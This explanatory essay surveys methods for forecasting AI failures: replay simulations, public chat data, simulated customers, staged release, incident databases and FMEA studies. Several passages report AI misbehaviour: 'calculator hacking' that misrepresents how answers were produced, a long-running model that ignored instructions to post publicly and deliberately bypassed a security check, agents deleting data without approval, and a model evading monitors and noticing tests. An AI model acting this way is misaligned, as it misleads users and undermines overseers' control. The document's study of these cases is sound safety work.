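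Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat the naive forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 failure modes whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Companies most want to know about these changes, but the comparison favors the simulation because selecting rates that changed guarantees that the naive forecast was wrong about every one. Nobody can make that selection before release. Among the nine failure modes with steadier rates, the simulation beat the naive forecast for three.

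A manager would want to know whether to believe the simulation when it predicts a big change. For GPT-5.4, its record is mixed. Of the five forecasts that differed most from GPT-5.2's rates, two were nearly right, one got the direction right but overestimated the change, and two, for fabricated facts and calculator hacking, got the direction wrong.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

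Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model did a calculation in the browser and passed it off as a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The user may get a correct answer but be misled about where it came from.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. Their automated audit found it in the simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, and they conclude that the method would have revealed it before release. But they ran that audit when they already knew about the behaviour, which was also easy to find because it had the highest rate in GPT-5.1 of any misaligned behaviour they measured. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new failure modes, as the researchers had predicted, so there were none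 for the simulation to find. The evidence that the method can find unknown failures therefore consists of one common behaviour, found in retrospect, and Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited.

The method did worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a steep fall, but the real rate more than tripled. Such errors could occur because the simulated product behaves differently from the real one, or because people have changed what they ask. To test the first cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Users' messages were then the same, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. To test the second, they compared that replay with GPT-5.4's replay of the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

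Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software, because they ran the model through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. The finding is hopeful because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month.

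Changes in how people use a model still affect how often it fails. For a typical failure mode, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mixture, but they now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

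### Simulating tools for coding agents

Copying the real product is much harder when the model can take actions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests, and the results often depend on the current state of other systems. The researchers also could not run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the failures they were trying to forecast, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

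They solved this by having a second language model simulate the tools. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. It could run harmless commands on the copied code and return the real output.

The researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, all with a complete record of the code. To measure realism, they showed a judge, also a version of GPT-5.4, two endings to the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

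This is good progress on a hard problem, but the result applies to a particular judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes a similar test in which GPT-5.6 Sol was both candidate and judge, and the simulated ending won 42% of the time. A convincing tool result may also be wrong, so a shoe shop that simulated its payment system could still miss the double refunds.

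### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would have the higher rate of a failure 63.9% of the time, modestly better than chance.

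*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model. An outsider with enough computing power could perhaps have found the behaviour without OpenAI's data. But the correlation with real rates fell to 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six failure modes most connected with agents and tools than for the rest. This is to be expected, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a greeting.

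Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. Of the 55 possible pairs of those 11 models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings. Everyday failures may be a good guide to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is correct. Only the first would let a company use ordinary conversations to judge how a model behaves when the stakes are high.

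### A bank's simulated customers

A company without suitable conversations to replay can simulate customers instead. Nubank does this with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator in which language models play customers with different problems and styles. A conversation can last several turns, with the simulated customer responding to each of the agent's messages. Two people from the company that makes Snowglobe co-wrote *Screen Before You Serve*, which describes this work, but the study is independent of OpenAI's.

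The bank compared simulated and real conversations for four released versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. It used 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each version, and a language model scored them against five criteria. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last, so plausible invented customers are evidently not enough to make a useful forecast.

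Snowglobe's simulated customers were not very realistic either. A typical one wrote 111 words over the whole conversation, while a typical real customer wrote 19. Nubank's specialists, who saw the conversations without labels, correctly identified 42 of 50 real ones and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

Even so, the bank found the simulation useful for deciding what to test on real customers. It tried 29 configurations of its newer card agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one based on Qwen3.5, a model whose weights anyone can download. In simulation, the new model failed to retrieve the right information in 35.2% of cases, against 2.4% for the existing one, so engineers improved its instructions before customers used it. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

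This supports a more modest use of simulation than OpenAI's. Nubank needs to know which version is better, and a simulator can rank versions correctly even if every rate it estimates is wrong. The live trial also tested only the candidate the bank had chosen, so it does not show whether the simulation led the bank to reject better ones.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts of this kind. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy before any other safeguards intervened. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that some estimates had significant biases.

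Three months later, OpenAI could have scored those forecasts in the GPT-5.6 card, but it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to make such checks a priority. This is a serious gap, because checking is the fifth step of the method and the main reason to trust the other four. A company that keeps improving its simulation makes its old forecasts harder to score, but it could avoid this by keeping a copy of the old graders and running them once more after release.

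The GPT-5.6 card also switched to comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel out. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. These forecasts need some caution because OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold and did not adjust for the number of comparisons. Twenty comparisons at that threshold would produce about two apparent changes by chance.

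The old method, Challenging Prompts, and the new one, simulation, gave different results for sexual content and gore. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content and clearly worse on gore. The simulation predicted more sexual content and no significant change in gore. Real use could show which method was right, so this would be a good test to publish.

One forecast in the card has some support from real use. The simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would become more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol as the coding agent, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. The simulation drew partly on tasks from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on the old model's data.

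OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger exercise of the same kind, using 54,218 replayed coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being in a test more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol, which might have made Astra look better than it is. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned being in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

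### What the method depends on

All these forecasts rely on automated graders. Because the same grader measures failures before and after release, the two rates can agree even when both are wrong. If the shoe shop's grader missed half of the invented policies, the shop would forecast 45 and count 45 after launch, so the forecast would look perfect even though customers had received 90. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but some are better than others. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the grader for fabricated facts is less precise.

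Graders that read the chain of thought also rely on the model to write down what it is doing, and models may do this less reliably in the future. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and it can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. If a model evaded monitors without being instructed to, graders could miss its deception both before and after release, making the forecast and measured rates equally low.

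Outsiders can make forecasts by replaying WildChat, but they need the developer's private records to find out whether those forecasts were right. Even validating WildChat required OpenAI's staff to compare it with private conversations. A new company may have no past conversations of its own to sample. It can invent customers, as Nubank does, but then it has to imagine what people will ask, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

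Past conversations also come from people who were using the old product. If the shoe shop's new chatbot can examine photographs, customers will start sending pictures of worn soles and broken buckles. Replaying old conversations, however many, won't show how the chatbot handles these pictures, because the old conversations don't contain any. Williams and colleagues tested their method on a series of fairly similar models, and they warn that their results don't show it would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

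## The case for learning about failures after release

The shoe shop will learn how its chatbot handles pictures of worn soles when customers start sending them. People who favour learning from release think companies will discover many failures this way. Customers change their habits once they have a product, and a few look for ways to cheat it. This behaviour doesn't exist before release, so a company can't analyse or sample it in advance. The company should therefore release gradually, watch closely, keep good records and fix problems quickly, even if that leaves less time for prediction.

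OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that the company cannot predict all the ways people will benefit from its technology or abuse it. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person at all mental work, to arrive in a single jump. It therefore thought it could learn little about that jump from early models and treated them with great caution, at first withholding its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, which would let people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment.

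*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes a related argument about society as a whole. It favours a broad set of defences against AI's risks and argues that the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also favours resilience over extraordinary government intervention, but it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance is a problem for this view, because a company that releases a product early on the grounds that others can absorb its failures may be relying on defences that nobody has funded.

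### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a product to more people, or gives it more power, one step at a time. The shoe shop might start with its own employees, who would quickly notice if the chatbot could not find an order. But they know the returns policy and have no reason to defraud their employer, so they would be poor stand-ins for customers.

Next, the shop could run the chatbot in shadow mode. Customers write in as usual and an employee answers them, while the chatbot drafts replies that only employees see. The shop learns how the chatbot interprets real questions and photographs without exposing customers to its bad answers. But the shop can't see how customers would have responded to the drafts, or what the payment system would have done with the refunds.

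To learn that, the shop has to let some customers use the chatbot, perhaps 1% of them at first and then 10%. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of at least one case in N conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For three of the failures that the shop eventually had, the chances in a month of 100,000 conversations would be:

| Failure mode | Cases per 100,000 | With 1% of customers | With 10% | With everyone |
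|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a returns policy the shop does not have | 90 | 59% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Refunds the same order twice | 12 | 11% | 70% | Over 99% |
| Gives one customer's address to another person | 1 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Releasing a product to a small group first reveals common failures while few people are exposed to them. The leaked address will probably not occur at this stage, and if it does, people may not notice it.

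The shop should pick 1% of its customers and send all their conversations to the chatbot. If it sent a random 1% of conversations, a customer who came back for a second refund would almost certainly reach an employee, and the double refund would hardly ever happen. The trial should also run long enough, because two weeks in June would include no Christmas returns and give fraudsters little chance to learn from each other.

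A company can repair a failure quickly only if somebody checks for it often. Suppose a customer posts the double-refund trick online and thousands of people copy it. Even with its daily limit on refunds, the shop could lose €62,000 before the accountant's monthly check, but only about €2,000 if somebody checks every day.

### The failures OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures early in a staged release. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods and gave some employees monitored access to it. The model then failed in ways that OpenAI's existing safety tests had not captured.

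In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit a public entry, getting past restrictions that should have kept it away from outside systems. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around a security check that blocked it. Earlier models had generally stopped at such barriers.

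OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks fine. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of these was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

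This episode is good evidence that a fixed set of tests can miss important failures. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards will catch unanticipated failures, because OpenAI gives no counts and tested the safeguards on the situations that had inspired them. It also doesn't show that the public has to be involved in finding such failures. OpenAI found these while only its own staff had the model, and the contest entry happened during an evaluation. A trial with a few users is still a pre-release test, so the episode supports expanding access carefully in stages more than releasing early.

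### When the harm comes first

OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Several later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a model from another company. OpenAI's model had disclosed only a clever training method, but if it had disclosed a customer's medical records, the company could not have taken those back either.

An obvious objection to learning from release is that somebody has to suffer a failure before anyone learns from it. Releasing in stages reduces the number of people harmed, but a customer is still in danger if the chatbot gives her address to a man she has fled. The shop can partly address this by withholding powers whose misuse can't be reversed. For example, it could let the chatbot send small refunds in the first month, but give it no access to addresses until it has a better record. The shop would then learn about minor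 failures from release, but someone must first work out which failures are minor, and the shop got that wrong about the leaked address.

Critics also doubt that companies will stop when they should. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the company's account of iterative deployment subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did suspend the long-running model without waiting for a disaster, which counts against this criticism. But suspending access for a few employees is much easier than withdrawing a product from paying customers while competitors keep selling theirs.

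The objection is most serious when the possible harm is so great that nobody could learn from it afterwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI partly agrees. It expects that some future models may have risks that are unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It might then test those models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models have developed.

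People still disagree about whether milder failures will give warning of the terrible ones. If AI improves smoothly, a model that could do enormous damage should follow weaker models that tried something similar and failed. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. Its earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, so anyone who had used them would have expected the new one to stop too, but it didn't. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

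### What a person notices and a test does not

A staged release is useful only if somebody recognises the failures. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes in unusual detail how this happened in one system, a set of AI agents that runs continuously and writes digests and analyses for its operator. In an earlier study of 22 incidents, Wu found that a person reading the output as an ordinary user had discovered about 70% of them. The system had more than 4,000 software tests and 827 other checks, but these caught almost none of the incidents. The reader noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that an analysis had never arrived.

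Wu thinks the most dangerous failures are those in which the system turns an internal error into convincing prose. In one case, the system requested data, received an error page instead, and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that did not exist. The software had run normally and the text was fluent, so only someone who read the analysis and thought about it was likely to object. Such failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone found them.

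Wu studied "silent" failures, meaning those that produced no usable warning. Tests were bound to catch few of these, because a failure that a test had reported promptly would not have counted as silent. The 70% is also a share of only the incidents that somebody eventually discovered, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

Wu then tried to automate the reader's work with an observer that applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents, such as searching for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule matches, a language model examines the text and must quote evidence for any failure it reports. In an offline test of the rules alone, the observer flagged all six examples of known failures and none of four sound texts. It missed all four held-out failures, including an invented report that a conference had accepted a paper. That report contained no suspicious phrase to search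 for.

The result of 0 out of 4 fits the view that past failures are a poor guide to new ones, but it is weak evidence. Wu deliberately chose cases that no rule covered, and the language model, which had a better chance of recognising something new, was not used. Even a detector that catches half of all new failures would miss four in a row about one time in 16. A bigger limitation is that the observer can only read text. Of the 24 incidents that Wu classified, 16 left no text for it to read, as when a program stopped running.

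Wu released the observer in stages, and each stage revealed different problems. In its first shadow-mode run, the observer mistook repeated star ratings for meaningless filler. Wu fixed this the same day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. Before looking at those results, Wu had written down the conditions for going live, because people who build a tool usually want to believe it is ready. Preparing to go live exposed a switch that was not connected to anything. On the first live day, an audit found that alerts labelled as affecting the system's quality scores could not affect them.

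The next twelve live days produced no alerts. Wu reports no accuracy figure for this period because there were no alerts to calculate it from, and their absence might mean that nothing went wrong or that the observer missed it. Later in August, Wu noticed that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label for one of its sources. The observer had missed this, so Wu added a sixth rule the same day. The best argument for this way of working is that once a person has caught a failure, software can check for it every day.

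All of this comes from a single system. Wu designed and ran it, built the observer with help from Anthropic's Claude, and classified the incidents without an independent check. The safeguards Wu added after the earlier incidents may also have made failures rarer by the time the observer went live. The study shows how people can find failures that thousands of tests miss, but another company has no reason to expect its figure to be near 70%.

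### Records of other people's failures

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database so that companies could learn from one another's failures before having similar ones themselves. The database was modeled on those in aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, in part because investigators record accidents and near misses in shared databases. In the paper's example, staff at a social network that plans to add automatic translation search the database for "translate". They find a case in which software turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. They could then at least label the text as a machine translation.

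Volunteers submit links, mostly to news articles, and the database's editors group all reports of one event under a single number. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) added two categories for submissions that don't fit this scheme. An "issue" is a harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A "variant" is a repeat of a known incident that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. The shoe shop's twelve double refunds would count as one incident with eleven variants.

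The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents in the monitor and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Much of the gap comes from how each collects its cases. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can count an accident twice if a lawsuit later brings it back into the news. The AI Incident Database has human editors but depends on a small group of people, with 123 named contributors sending 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

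Both records are badly skewed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record, and get the record to a person who will report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would get through all six. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is likely to get in, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably isn't. The shop's double refunds are also unlikely to get in, since the shop has no reason to tell a journalist about them.

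Raw counts can therefore misrepresent a trend. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that the actual number of such replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly would then have fallen from about 60% to 33%, even as more people received a harmful reply. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot, and the researchers calculated only a 59% chance of this pattern.

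Compulsory reporting could correct some of the skew, but existing laws are narrow. As of May 2026, the EU required reports of serious incidents involving certain systems but didn't require regulators to publish them, and California's law covered only a handful of developers and the most serious incidents. Until that changes, the databases are better for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are. A product manager can still learn what might go wrong from a relevant example, even if the sample isn't representative.

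### Finding the relevant incident

With thousands of incidents on record, a company needs a way to find the few that matter to its product. *RiskLens* presents a tool for this that draws on 2,034 incidents. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes the planned product and every past incident by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. The tool then gives each incident a relevance score:

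score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, s measures how similar their written descriptions are, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The tool learned the weights (the βs) from 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. A shared type of technology has the largest weight (1.18), followed by a shared field of use (1.06). An incident in which an airline's chatbot misdescribed a refund rule could therefore rank fairly high for the shoe shop, even though the businesses are different. The user sees the top five incidents, along with imagined scenarios in which the new product fails in a similar way.

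The researchers compared these rankings with those of a simpler tool that used only the similarity of the descriptions. Across 50 products, a judge preferred the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing service, for example, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler tool suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The result was similar for products collected after the training period, with RiskLens preferred in 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%).

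However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from, so the tool may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. One of the researchers rated 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance, but an outsider's ratings would have been more convincing.

The researchers also watched 21 people use the tool to assess a product. Participants rated their own plans more highly afterwards on all 11 measures, but the study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just by thinking about them for longer. Their comments led the researchers to add 13 features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. The expanded tool won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%) against the simpler one. Because the judge now used criteria drawn from the same comments, the rise from 86.2% doesn't show how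 much the new features helped.

All these figures measure whether an incident looks relevant to a product, not whether the product later failed in that way. The products are also changing quickly. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products in the first collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18% of those added later. Even the closest past incidents may not be very relevant to a new kind of product.

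### Failures that have not happened yet

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying mistake the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. It is the tendency to believe that every kind of harm that could occur has already occurred, and that nothing will be worse than the worst so far. A database of incidents can encourage this belief because it looks comprehensive. The shop could guard against every chatbot failure in the database and still be unprepared for one that no chatbot has yet had.

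Carpenter and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, where waiting for the first incident is plainly unacceptable. They divide possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their remedy is to move events out of the last group by deliberate effort, in a repeated process with six steps:

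1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that really occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a revised picture of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process begins again.

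The method has a precedent in terrorism insurance. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction.

The shoe shop could do the same on a small scale. One employee writes a story in which a video about the double-refund trick spreads over a weekend, before the shop has set any daily limit, and 3,000 people claim €60 each. A colleague who didn't help write the story puts the chance of this happening at 1 in 50 a year. The loss would be €180,000, or an average of €3,600 a year, which the shop can compare with the cost of a fix. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. They expect the exercise to raise some fears and calm others, because a frightening idea may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

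This is a sensible addition to learning from release, but it loses some of that view's main advantage, that nobody had to think of the failures beforehand. The probabilities are also hard to check, since most of the imagined events will never happen. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove the deeper uncertainty, since a team has no way to count the stories it has not thought of.

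## How complete lists of failures have proved to be

People can check how complete a list of failures was only after the product or process has been in use, by collecting reports of the failures that occurred and counting how many were on the list. Few fields have done this, although some have been making such lists for decades. Several of the best studies come from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the early 1990s and keep their own records of incidents.

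### Hospitals

In 2009, teams at two large teaching hospitals in England each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that require blood-level monitoring. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then looked up incidents involving these drugs that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 incidents that fell within the scope of the analysis, or 59%. With so few incidents, the long-run share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 75%.

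This was easier than forecasting, because the incidents had already happened in the organisation where the team members worked. Seven of the nine incidents the teams missed were omitted doses, in which a patient did not receive a drug that was due. This was the most common failure in the records, and one of the standard FMEA prompts is whether a function might not happen at all. The teams missed the simplest way for the step to fail even though they had the step on their chart and knew the process well. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists around the wards identified the same main steps as they did.

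The teams' estimates of frequency did not match the records either. They expected most of the failures at least once a month, but the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The one failure that the teams expected every three or four days was "rare" according to the person who reported it. Hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams may have been closer to the truth than the records. But Shebl and colleagues also found little relation between a failure's probability score and how often staff reported it. Under-reporting could explain that only if staff report some failures much more readily than others, which is possible.

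Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe how seven staff at a British cancer centre spent about 30 hours listing 36 failure modes in radiotherapy for lung cancer. The list covered 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that colleagues reported over two years. Of the 13 it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two more, staff did not take a weekly scan, and in another, nobody told the patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

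Most of the misses in both studies were therefore things that happened late or not at all, possibly because people asked to imagine danger think of somebody doing something wrong. The entries the cancer centre rated most severe included treating the wrong patient and outlining the wrong part of the body. The shoe shop's list has the same bias. It includes the chatbot sending refunds it should not send, but omits customers never getting refunds they are owed.

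A German radiotherapy clinic provides a better test because it made its list before collecting the reports. The clinic started with 23 failure modes (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024, *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*). Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, and 133 of them concerned the kind of risk the list was meant to cover. Of those 133, 91 (68%) matched an entry on the list.

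That figure makes the list look more complete than it was. One failure mode, in which somebody left an organ off the treatment plan, mislabelled it or outlined it wrongly, accounted for 68 reports. Without it, the list covered 23 of 65 reports, or 35%. The share is similar if we count kinds of failure instead of reports. The 91 reports matched 11 entries, and the clinic derived 16 new failure modes from the other 42 reports, so the list contained 11 of 27 failure modes, or 41%. Some of the 16 may not have occurred, since the clinic included anything that might have contributed to an incident. On the other hand, the reporting screen showed a button for each known failure mode, and a busy person may have pressed the closest match even if it didn't fit.

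The new failure modes were about as serious as the old ones, judging by their risk priority numbers. The highest-scoring new one was creating a second record for a patient who had been treated before, which could leave staff unaware of the earlier radiation. Staff filed no reports of 12 of the original 23 failure modes. Kornek and colleagues could not conclude that these failures were rarer than the experts had thought, because they might have happened without being reported. They therefore lowered no frequency ratings, and the reports justified raising only one.

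### Process plants and a car's brakes

The longest record comes from the process industry. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, reports on risk analyses of 105 plants over 36 years, most of which relied on HAZOP workshops. These plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analysts had predicted half of the accidents, but these happened anyway because of poor safety management. The other half involved rare types of hazard that the analysts did not know about at the time. Taylor ran the workshops, so this is not an independent check, but somebody defending their own work would have little reason to exaggerate how many accidents it missed.

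A score like this can understate how complete a list was, because a failure that somebody foresaw and prevented never appears in the records. Suppose 20 kinds of accident would happen at a plant if nobody took precautions. The analysts name 16 of them, and the plant prevents 12 of those. Eight kinds of accident then happen, and four of them were on the list. The list scores 50%, although the analysts found 80% of the dangers. The same thing can happen in a hospital or a shoe shop. It is therefore hard to say what share of all the hazards Taylor's analysts found, but they still failed to foresee about 41 major accidents.

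Would a different method have found more? Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA produced 22. Some were the same, and the two lists together contained 30 distinct hazards. Eleven were on both lists, 11 were only on STPA's, and eight were only on FMEA's. (The researchers count 13 in common, because two of STPA's entries were broad enough to match two of FMEA's each.)

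Leveson expects STPA to find dangers that older tools miss, and here it did. But FMEA also found hazards that STPA missed, such as an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors. Neither method found any hazards caused by human error. The researchers suggest that this is because the system needs little human input, but the result is still surprising because the system starts by warning a driver.

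The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both lists missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the 11 shared hazards are counted once each, FMEA found 19 and STPA found 22, which suggests a total of

(19 × 22) / 11 = 38

or eight hazards that neither method found. This assumes that the two analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to spot. In practice, an obvious hazard is usually obvious to both analysts, so the real total is probably higher. The lists also came from different people, one of whom had 20 years of industry experience, so some of the differences may be between the analysts and not the methods. Nobody compared either list with later accidents.

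### What AI developers and researchers write about

AI has no equivalent of the German clinic's study, partly because companies seldom publish an FMEA of their products. Researchers have had to use looser lists. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card is a description that developers publish with a model, and it sometimes lists the model's risks. The researchers compared these risks with 967 from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from published frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven categories that the repository's compilers had already used for its risks.

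Developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content (44% of their mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about technical limitations (37%, compared with 24%). The figures for the other five categories are:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
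| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

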